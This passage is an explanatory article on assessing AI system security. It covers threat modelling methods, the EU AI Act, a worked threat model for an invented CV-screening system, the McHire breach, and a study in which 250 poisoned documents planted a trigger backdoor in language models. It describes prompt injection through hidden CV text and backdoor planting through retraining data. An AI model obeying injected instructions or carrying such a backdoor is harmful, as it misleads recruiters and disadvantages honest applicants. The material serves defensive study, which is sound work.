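# Assessing the Security of AI Systems: Threat Models, Consultants' Audits and the EU AI Act

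## Threat models, AI pipelines and the EU AI Act in outline

A security assessment of an AI system examines how someone could make the system fail, leak information or act against the people who run it, and which protections are worth their cost. It covers the model, its training data, the surrounding software and any connected systems. Companies assess their own products or hire outside consultants to do so. In the European Union, parts of this work are also becoming a legal duty under the AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026.

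Attacks on systems that learn from data are older than chatbots. In its taxonomy of such attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates demonstrations against spam classifiers to 2004 and the first corruption of training data to 2006, in software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Language models add a newer problem, because they take in text from strangers and many can now also send emails, run programs or change files.

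### The AI pipeline and its assets

An AI pipeline is the chain from data collection through training, testing and deployment to monitoring, including the software and services each stage uses. An asset is anything along that chain that would cause harm if it were stolen, altered or lost. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires those who build AI systems, run them or control their data to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them.

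Suppose a software company builds a system that ranks job applications and sells it to employers. The company first collects old applications and the hiring decisions that followed. An attacker might steal the applicants' personal details, or alter the records, since the model will learn whatever pattern they contain. ETSI warns that developers who use public data will probably discover poisoned material only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where the data came from.

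Training comes next. Few companies train a language model from scratch. Most take one that another organisation has pre-trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. The assets here include the training code, the software libraries, the pre-trained model and the finished weights, which are the numbers that store what the model has learned. A thief who copies the weights has the product and can also practise attacks on it in private. NIST remarks that stealing a model is, for this reason, often a step toward another attack.

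During testing, the company checks the model on examples it kept out of the training data. Anyone who can alter those examples can hide a fault introduced earlier.

In deployment, the model runs behind a web service, with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), access keys to other services and a stream of incoming job applications. These are all assets, as is the service's availability when recruiters need it. Monitoring produces logs, which contain copies of much of the data that has passed through the system and provide evidence if something goes wrong, so an attacker may want to read or erase them. If the company retrains the model on recruiters' feedback, monitoring becomes another round of data collection, with the same exposure as the first. ETSI adds a final phase that companies easily forget, the secure disposal of data and models when a system is retired.

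Different organisations often carry out different stages of this chain. The software company may never see the data used to train the model it fine-tunes, and the employer may see neither the data nor the model.

### The main classes of attack

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters data that a model learns from or looks up, to change the model's behaviour. Someone with access to the old hiring records could mark rejected candidates from one college as hired, and the model would learn to favour that college.

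Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained model or component that others build on. Anyone who downloads it downloads the damage with it, and a company that fine-tunes the model may see no sign of the tampering.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input that makes it give a wrong output. NIST's examples include black and white stickers that made a classifier mislabel road signs, and printed spectacle frames that caused face recognition errors.

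Confidentiality attacks extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system, sometimes using only well-chosen queries. NIST classifies them as "privacy" attacks but notes that "confidentiality" is the more common term in traditional security.

In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that overrides the instructions a developer gave to a language model. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the attacker hides it in an email, web page or CV that the model later processes for someone else.

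NIST also sorts attacks by purpose. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results, or extract secrets from it. With generative systems, an attacker may also want to get past the owner's restrictions on use. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system, from black-box attackers, who can send inputs and see outputs but know little or nothing else, to white-box attackers, who know everything about it, including its training data and model architecture. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, while testers use white-box attacks to see how a system performs in the worst case. A statement that a product "resisted attack" therefore means little unless the testers specify which kind of attacker they simulated.

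### How AI differs from ordinary software

Unlike ordinary software, whose rules are written by programmers and can be read by a reviewer, a trained model gets its behaviour from data and stores it in weights. A reviewer who finds a fault therefore has no line of code to correct. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. Most defences are used because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

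A language model can also answer the same input differently on different runs, so testers can offer only statistical assurances, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. If an attack fails in all of 100 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That may be enough for an attacker who can resubmit the same document under new names.

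The most consequential difference applies to language models in particular, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this in the centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* with an example from recruitment. A developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then passes it the CV. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve them, the model receives the developer's instruction and the candidate's as one stretch of text. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all of that text, and nothing inside the model marks which part is instruction and which is data.

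David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. NIST calls the two flaws similar. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar remedy. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which are database requests written so that the engine never treats a user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, label the untrusted part of the input or scan for suspicious text, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. He expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. His account is compatible with NIST's, because the two flaws have a similar cause even though the remedy for SQL injection isn't available for prompt injection.

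Two common designs expose an AI system to more attacks. In the first, retrieval, the system looks up documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input. The ranking system might fetch the job description and the employer's hiring policy this way. Anyone who can edit those documents can insert text into the model's input, even without an account on the system.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools as well as producing text. It works in a loop. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. An injected instruction can make an agent send an email or delete a file, whereas a system that only writes text would just produce bad text. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool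 the model can call. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Job applicants cannot send messages from the personnel department's account, so by this rule a model processing an applicant's CV should not be able to either.

### Threat modelling

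A threat model is a structured account of what a system contains, who might attack it and how, and what its owners do about it. Fifteen practitioners and researchers wrote the most widely cited short guide, the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, in which they reduce the task to four questions.

The first question is "What are we working on?" Analysts usually answer it with a data flow diagram, which shows the system's components, its data stores, the outside parties and the data that moves between them. They mark the trust boundaries on the diagram, where data or commands pass from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* lists examples such as the boundary between the public internet and a private network, or between two processes on one machine. Requests that cross a boundary often require checking who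 sent them and whether the sender has permission, and the receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted or block it.

The ranking system has an obvious boundary where applicants' uploaded files enter the company's software. A second boundary, between the model and whatever acts on its output, is easy to leave off the diagram because the company owns both sides. But the output may carry an applicant's hidden instruction, and a mail server that acts on it without checking is in effect taking instructions from the applicant.

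The second question is "What can go wrong?" Two Microsoft engineers, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), defined the terms for answering it in *The threats to our products*. They define a threat as any potential occurrence, malicious or not, that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is the action that exploits the vulnerability. In the example, the threat is that an unsuitable candidate reaches the top of the list, the vulnerability is that the model receives text a recruiter can't see, and the attack is uploading a doctored CV.

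The same paper introduced STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials make up the name. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote it for Microsoft's product teams and used the Windows software of the day as examples. It appeared in an internal company journal on 1 April 1999. According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper was not publicly available for more than a decade, though the method spread. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes how analysts take each element of the data flow diagram in turn and ask whether any of the six threats applies to it.

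| Category | Meaning | Example in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | An attacker publishes a doctored model under a well-known developer's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | An insider edits the hiring records from which the model learns |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A recruiter changes a ranking and denies it, and the system kept no log |
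| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | One applicant's queries draw out another applicant's details |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable or unusable | A flood of enormous documents ties up the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | Text in a CV causes an agent to send email as the recruiter |

STRIDE's categories cover more of AI security than their age would suggest. Data poisoning is a form of tampering, and extracting training data is information disclosure. Evasion fits badly because an attacker can make the model give a wrong answer while using their own name, submitting a permitted kind of file and altering nothing that the system stores. The Infosecurity Magazine piece attributes this difficulty to STRIDE having been designed for software that behaves the same way every time. Several groups have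 since written methods specific to AI.

To answer "What are we going to do about it?", assessors choose controls, taking cost into account. A control is any measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful, whether a technical barrier, a check by a person or a decision to leave a feature out. To choose among controls, assessors rank threats by risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity, and this definition also works for security. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is called residual risk, and someone has to accept it. Kohnfelder and Garg already allowed product teams to leave some denial-of-service threats unaddressed, provided the teams identified them and gave reasons. Residual risk tends to be larger with AI. ETSI tells developers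 and operators to recognise that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite their controls, and David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the residual risk from prompt injection.

Answering the last question, "Did we do a good enough job?", calls for testing, such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. The question also needs to be asked repeatedly. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends continuous refinement over a single delivery, which matters for AI because a supplier can replace the model underneath a product while the product's own code stays the same. ETSI therefore advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again. The four questions predate the 2020 Manifesto. Tufts University traces them to *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*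 by Adam Shostack, who also co-wrote the Manifesto.

### The AI Act in outline

Threat modelling is voluntary in most places, but the AI Act is binding law across the European Union, and it focuses on risks to the people a system might harm. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained only the risk-based rules for AI systems; the Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept that structure.

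The Act has four levels for AI systems. The top level is prohibited practices, of which the European Commission counts nine. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases. The ninth, new in 2026, concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists it as two separate points.

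The next class is high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used, and Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by Annex I, which includes lifts and toys, or a safety component of one. Both routes have exceptions. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the invented ranking system clearly belongs in this class. Providers of high-risk systems must meet strict requirements, including on cybersecurity.

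Below that, some systems have only transparency duties. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, needs a label. Everything else counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no rules for it. The Commission's examples are video games and spam filters.

The AI Act's risk levels are based on possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and they are a poor guide to how often or how skilfully people will attack a system. Spam filters are in the lowest level, yet they are among the oldest targets in NIST's history of attacks. A CV-screening system would be high-risk even if nobody ever tried to manipulate it. A company that only classifies its system under the Act has therefore not assessed its security.

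The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many different systems. Their developers have duties on matters such as transparency and copyright, whatever anyone later builds with the models. Developers of models that may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from the most advanced capabilities, must also assess and mitigate those risks.

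Duties under the Act depend mainly on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under their authority in a professional capacity. In the example, the developer of the underlying language model is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is a deployer. Even if the software company is based in California, the Act applies if it sells to employers in the EU or if only the system's output is used there. The Act doesn't cover military and national security systems or systems built solely for scientific research.

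A deployer can become a provider. An employer does so if it commissions its own ranking system and puts it into service under its own name. ETSI, which calls the Act's providers "developers" and its deployers "system operators", notes that an operator who changes a system can also become a provider.

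## A threat model for a CV-screening system

The ranking system introduced earlier is constructed. No company sells it and its scores are illustrative judgements, but real recruitment products have similar parts.

A software company runs the system for many employers at once. Applicants upload their CVs through a web portal. A parser opens each file, extracts the text and stores it in a database that holds every employer's applicants. The ranking model is another firm's language model, which the company fine-tuned on past hiring. It takes a CV and a job description and produces a score from 0 to 100 with a two-sentence summary. Recruiters see the scores and summaries on a dashboard, where they can also open the original CVs and record whom they reject, interview or hire. A monthly job retrains the ranking model on those decisions. A few administrators at the software company can see and export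 every employer's applicants. The ranking model has no tools, so it cannot send an email or change a record.

### Listing the assets

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), who work at Intel, argue that analysts should begin with the things an attacker could affect rather than with a catalogue of known attacks. They name eight types of AI asset. In the CV system these are the inputs (CVs, job descriptions and the company's standing instructions), the outputs (scores and summaries), any details that explain an output, the datasets, the model's parameters, the training settings, the criteria for approving a new version, and the results of those checks. A company that writes its asset list from memory will probably include only the applicant database and perhaps the model's parameters. Test results are easy to overlook, but a report that the ranking model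 handles two-column CVs badly would help an attacker.

This list covers only AI assets, so the company adds its ordinary ones, such as the applicant database, staff accounts, access keys and the availability of the service.

The company uses MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats to AI agents, as a second check. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) lists the method's seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Under evaluation and observability, the company notices that it forgot its logs. It has almost nothing to enter under agent frameworks or the agent ecosystem, because the ranking model calls no tools and exchanges nothing with other agents.

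### Data flows and trust boundaries

The data flow diagram has four outside parties (applicants, recruiters, administrators and the developer of the base model), five processes (portal, parser, ranking model, dashboard and retraining job), two data stores (the applicant database and the training set) and twelve data flows.

| Data flow | What moves | Trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant to portal | CV file, contact details | Yes, from the public internet |
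| Portal to parser | The unopened file | No |
| Parser to applicant database | Extracted text | No |
| Database to ranking model | CV text, job description | Yes, a stranger's text joins the company's instructions |
| Ranking model to dashboard | Score and summary | Yes, the output may carry a stranger's text |
| Database to dashboard | Original CVs, contact details | No |
| Recruiter and dashboard, both ways | Ranked lists, decisions | Yes, from the employer's staff |
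| Administrator to dashboard | Account changes, exports | Yes, from a person with wide powers |
| Dashboard to training set | Recruiters' decisions | Yes, from the employer's staff to the next version of the model |
| Training set to retraining job | CVs and decisions | No |
| Base-model developer to retraining job | Pre-trained weights | Yes, from another organisation |
| Retraining job to ranking model | New weights | No |

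*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE to AI systems and has analysts tag "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram. (Mauri and Damiani's earlier method, from 2021, is also called STRIDE-AI.) The tag suits the point where CV text enters the ranking model. A filter there might miss one hidden instruction in twenty, whereas a login check with that failure rate would be considered broken.

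### Deriving the threats

With STRIDE, analysts work through the diagram and ask which types of threat apply to each element. In the version that Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen taught their students, described in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, they ask two questions about each outside party (spoofing and repudiation), three about each data flow or data store (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service), and all six about each process. The CV system has 4 outside parties, 12 data flows, 2 data stores and 5 processes, which makes 4 × 2 + 12 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 6 = 80 questions. Analysts then merge similar questions and drop those that turn up no threat, which leaves nine threats for this system.

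Applicants are behind four of these threats. An applicant can hide instructions in a CV to raise its rank. This attack fits awkwardly into classic STRIDE, because the applicant gains no new rights on any computer. STRIDE-AI redefines each STRIDE category for AI, so elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", or getting a model past the limits its developers set. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and the poisoning of an agent's stored context. Only prompt injection matters for the CV system today, but the others would matter if the company let the ranking model send interview invitations.

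An applicant can also upload a file that exploits a flaw in the parser to take it over, or flood the portal with enormous documents. A fourth, less obvious threat is that hidden text might leave the score alone but add a link to a fake login page to the summary, where a recruiter is likely to trust it. The company found this threat by checking its list against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Security practitioners maintain this list of common weaknesses, which includes improper handling of a model's output.

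Four more threats involve people with accounts. A recruiter might change a ranking and deny having done so. A recruiter at one employer might write job descriptions to extract what the ranking model memorised in training about another employer's applicants. Someone might steal an administrator's account. A recruiter might also feed false decisions into the retraining data.

The company first pictured that last threat as a recruiter favouring friends, but the asset-centric method suggests a worse one, in which a recruiter helps to plant a backdoor in the ranking model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish nine capabilities that an attacker can have over an asset: four kinds of reading, four kinds of writing, and the power to withhold it. They single out "contribute", the ability to add data to an asset without being able to read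 the rest, as especially damaging for AI. According to the paper, an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor must be able to contribute to the training data and later make limited changes to inputs. Applicants can do both, because the model ranks their CVs, which are then added to the training set with the recruiter's decision attached. They do not control that decision, but a dishonest recruiter could mark a batch of CVs containing an odd phrase as hires, and anyone who knows the phrase could then use it. How many CVs that would take is a question for experiments on poisoning.

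The ninth threat is a tampered base model. When a company cannot inspect how a component was trained, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise writing down what an attacker could have done to it. They also advise giving a reason for each assumed limit on the attacker, such as the supplier's reputation or records of where the model came from. Other products that use the same model can reuse these assumptions as long as the reasons still hold.

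### An attack tree for the hidden instruction

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works down to the steps that would achieve it. For the threat of hidden instructions, the goal is to get an unsuitable applicant to the top of a recruiter's list. The attacker can achieve this through any one of the tree's three main branches.

- Influence one ranking (all three steps needed)
  - Hidden text survives the parser
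  - The ranking model follows it
  - The recruiter does not notice
- Change the ranking model (either step is enough)
  - Feed false decisions into retraining
  - Supply a tampered base model that favours a trigger phrase
- Change the list afterwards (both steps needed)
  - Get into a recruiter's or administrator's account
  - Edit the ranking without leaving a trace in the logs

The tree shows where a control would help most. Suppose hidden text survives the parser 90% of the time, the ranking model then follows it 50% of the time, and recruiters miss the result 60% of the time. The first branch then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. A parser that let through only 10% of hidden text would cut this to 0.03 without any change to the ranking model. This calculation assumes that the other two rates stay the same, but they may rise, because a better parser stops the crude attempts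 first and the ones that survive may be those that also fool the model and the recruiter.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, helps fill in the branches of the tree above. It arranges techniques by stage of attack, from reconnaissance to impact. The tree begins with an uploaded CV, but a careful attacker would first find out which screening product the employer uses and might rent it to practise on. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that analysts using ATLAS must go through the whole product again for each new attack, including parts that other people built and the analysts cannot see. They still recommend using both approaches.

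### Scores and controls

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score each attack by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on the skill and tools an attacker needs. It is 1 if the attack takes large resources and has no public tools, and 5 if almost anyone could run it with automated tools. Impact ranges from a negligible loss of quality to a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and below 6 is low.

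| Threat | Score | Main control | Rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a CV | 5 × 3 = 15 | Discard text that a human reader could not see | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Hostile file takes over the parser | 3 × 4 = 12 | Isolate the parser so that only plain text leaves it | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Harmful link in a summary | 3 × 4 = 12 | Show summaries as plain text, without links | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Tampered base model | 2 × 5 = 10 | Check the developer's digital signature on the file | 1 × 5 = 5 |
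| Stolen administrator account | 2 × 5 = 10 | Cap bulk exports and raise an alert for each | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Manipulated recruiter feedback | 2 × 4 = 8 | Limit each account's share of the training set; compare each new version with the old | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Extraction of applicants' data through the model | 2 × 4 = 8 | Remove names and contact details before training | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Flood of enormous documents | 4 × 2 = 8 | Limit file sizes and uploads | 2 × 2 = 4 |
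| Recruiter denies changing a ranking | 3 × 2 = 6 | Keep a log that recruiters cannot edit | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Hidden instructions get the highest likelihood because writing them takes no skill, but an impact of only 3 because a recruiter still interviews whoever ranks at the top. STRIDE-AI would give tampering with weights a likelihood of 1. The company chose 2 because an attacker can publish a doctored copy under a familiar name without breaking into anything.

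Isolating the parser does not stop a hostile file from taking it over, so the likelihood stays at 3, but it leaves the attacker with little of value to reach. It also adds a trust boundary between the parser and the database. Discarding invisible text makes the hidden instruction less likely but does not remove the threat, because an applicant can also put an instruction in plain view and hope that nobody reads that far. The signature check is weaker than its score suggests, because it shows only that nobody altered the file after the developer signed it and cannot reveal what happened during training.

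STRIDE-AI's own case study shows how unreliable rescoring can be. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz attacked a test chatbot whose input included customers' emails, running each of 50 hostile prompts three times. Before the fixes 80% of attempts succeeded, and afterwards 15%. (The rates seem to be rounded to the nearest five points, since 85% of the 30 attempts in one category is not a whole number.) They cut the likelihood from 4 to 2, so the risk score fell from a critical 20 to a medium 10. On their scale, though, likelihood measures the skill and tools an attacker needs, and they give no evidence that either changed. Even at a 15% success rate, someone who tries five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, if attempts are independent.

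### One changed assumption

The stolen administrator account got a likelihood of 2 because the company assumed that everyone uses single sign-on, one central login for all its services, with a second check such as a code on a phone. If one old support account accepts a password alone, the likelihood rises to 4 and the score doubles to 20, moving the threat from joint fourth place to first. It also ranks first after controls, with a score of 16.

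*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, contains a similar case. It rates the risk of an attacker wasting a system's tokens higher in one scenario than in its general list, because the attacker needs no special privileges in that scenario, while the general entry assumes high privileges.

Assumptions about logins are easy to make without noticing. In the last year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues asked four student teams to specify login requirements before applying STRIDE. All four assumed that some login check existed. After the analysis, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts.

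Likelihoods can also go out of date even if the system doesn't change. The rating of 3 for the attack on the parser assumes that few people have the skill to find a flaw in it and move on to the rest of the network. If AI tools make that skill cheap to hire, the likelihood rises to 4 and the score to 16, and the attack on the parser overtakes hidden instructions, which topped the original list.

### The objection to multiplying scores

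The numbers from 1 to 5 only rank threats. An impact of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so the product of two such numbers has no clear meaning. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known case against these tables, shows that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. They can also do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is true of many security risks.

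Suppose hidden instructions succeed 200 times a year and cost €500 each time, while someone steals an administrator's account once every twenty years at a cost of €10 million. The expected yearly loss is €100,000 from the hidden instructions and €500,000 from the stolen account, yet the table scores them 15 and 10. The ranking also depends on the numbers assigned to the impact levels. If the five levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the hidden instructions would score 5 × 4 = 20 and the stolen account 2 × 16 = 32.

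The usual defence of scores is that they are only for triage, to decide what a team looks at first. This is fair if the team uses them that way, for instance by reviewing every threat with an impact of 5, whatever its product. It fails once someone uses a low score to dismiss a threat, and the tampered base model, now at 5 and in the low band, is the kind of threat that would be dismissed. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement, and plan a study in which several assessors score the same system.

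### How well the methods work

The papers on AI-specific methods demonstrate the methods but do not compare teams that used them with teams that did not. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work through two examples, a company search assistant and a coding agent. Zambare and colleagues applied MAESTRO to one prototype agent that monitors networks, then staged two attacks on it, one of which tampered with the agent's log history. The attacks slowed the agent down, which confirms that the threats were real but does not show that MAESTRO finds more threats than another method would.

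ASTRIDE's claims go furthest beyond its evidence. The tool automates threat modelling by having several image-reading models examine a system's diagram and another language model merge their findings. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic records, and they report training curves and sample outputs. In one sample, a model found one threat before training and three afterwards. The paper concludes that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but it gives no figures for precision or missed threats. Its training curves also suggest overfitting, meaning the model learned its training examples too closely.

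Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent test in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They applied three other AI-specific methods to a real company's system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports, so its inputs resemble the CV system's. They then compared the results with the OWASP Top 10. One method missed prompt injection, and all three missed the same five of the nine categories that applied. Those five included supply-chain weaknesses and improper output handling, which in the CV system cover the tampered base model and the harmful link in a summary. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", but they had only read a report on the results and had not used the methods.

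A better test needs a list of correct answers, which is hard to get. *Auspex* (2025) reports a trial of a threat-modelling assistant at the bank JPMorgan Chase on eight real banking systems that the bank's experts had already modelled. The experts' work could not serve as the standard because their methods varied too much. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes using deliberately vulnerable applications, and compares an AI-assisted tool with Microsoft's on two of them.

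The evidence for ordinary STRIDE is better. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison of two versions of the method. Scandariato and colleagues measured how many threats STRIDE misses by having 57 master's students, over three years, apply it in teams to a digital newspaper system. Experts judged the results. In the first two years, the ten teams had an average precision of 0.81, so about four in five of the threats they reported were correct. Their average recall was 0.36, so they found only about a third of the threats that applied. The average team identified 21 correct threats and overlooked 39. The best team found 53 and the worst found 8, and teams that spent longer did not find more. In the third year, with four teams and a system that had some security controls, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31.

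The teams were students rather than professionals, and all worked on much the same system. The experts counted missed threats using Microsoft's published catalogue, which the teams could consult, so the figures don't cover attacks outside it. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a tidy list is complete. If the analysts of the CV system had the same recall as the average team, they would have found nine of about 25 threats.

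### Checking the model against McHire

A real case can show what such a list leaves out. McHire is the recruitment site of McDonald's, where a chatbot called Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, collects applicants' details and gives them a personality test. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining it. They describe what they found in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

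They first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed because the chatbot seemed to be limited to fixed replies. Then they noticed that the login page for restaurant owners had a separate link for Paradox.ai staff, outside McDonald's single sign-on. An old test account there accepted a default password of six consecutive digits. The account belonged to a test restaurant, but any logged-in user could retrieve any applicant's record by supplying its number, because an internal interface didn't check whether the user had a right to see it. The records contained names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses, application progress and a token that gave access to the applicant's account, including the chat messages.

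Carroll and Curry put the number of applicants at more than 64 million, which matches the numbering of the records. But Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) states that most of the records contained no personal information. According to the company, the researchers retrieved seven records, five of which had personal details, and nobody else used the account. It also says that the system exposed no Social Security numbers and that only one client was affected. The researchers could therefore have read a very large number of people's details, but how many is not public, and there is no sign that anyone misused the details.

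Paradox.ai accepted responsibility. It admitted that nobody had logged into the test account since 2019, that it should have shut the account down and that its penetration tests had missed the interface flaw. By the researchers' timeline, the password stopped working within two hours of their report. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said that it had ordered an immediate fix and that the effect was limited.

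The threat model for the CV system does only moderately well against this case. Its highest-scoring threat, the hidden instruction, was not involved. The model included the old password-only account, but only after the company questioned its assumption about single sign-on. The missing permission check is not on the list of threats. The table of data flows shows no trust boundary between the applicant database and the dashboard, because the software company owns both. But the database holds every employer's applicants, and each user who requests a record should see only one employer's. The company therefore has to add a boundary there and a tenth threat, a logged-in user reading another employer's records. With a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, this threat scores 20 and goes to the top of the original list. An ordinary control, checking on every request that the account is allowed to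 see the record, lowers the likelihood to 1 and the score to 5.

A later report also casts doubt on the rating for stolen administrator accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox.ai administrator in June 2025, including the login for the company's single sign-on. The malware also took a browser cookie marked as valid until December. Depending on the settings, a thief can use such a cookie to skip the second check, so a likelihood of 2 may be too low even where single sign-on covers every account. Paradox.ai said that few of the passwords still worked. The company had passed two well-known security audits in 2019, but said that it did not then hold its contractors to its own security standards.

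## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

A dishonest recruiter who wants to plant a backdoor in the CV-screening system has to know how many doctored CVs it would take. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look fairly safe, because even a tiny percentage of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could place in it. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the AI company Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published evidence that a percentage is the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they trained, however much clean text the model had learned from.

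### How the experiment worked

The team trained language models from scratch at four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. To separate the effect of data from the effect of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

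The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. According to Anthropic's account of the study, researchers can measure gibberish as soon as pre-training ends, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write vulnerable code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

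The measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text had visibly broken down.

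With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at all four sizes. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The 600-million-parameter model ended with a rise of about 240 and the two largest with 400 or more, but with 500 documents the final rise was similar in all four.

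### Why the count matters more than the share

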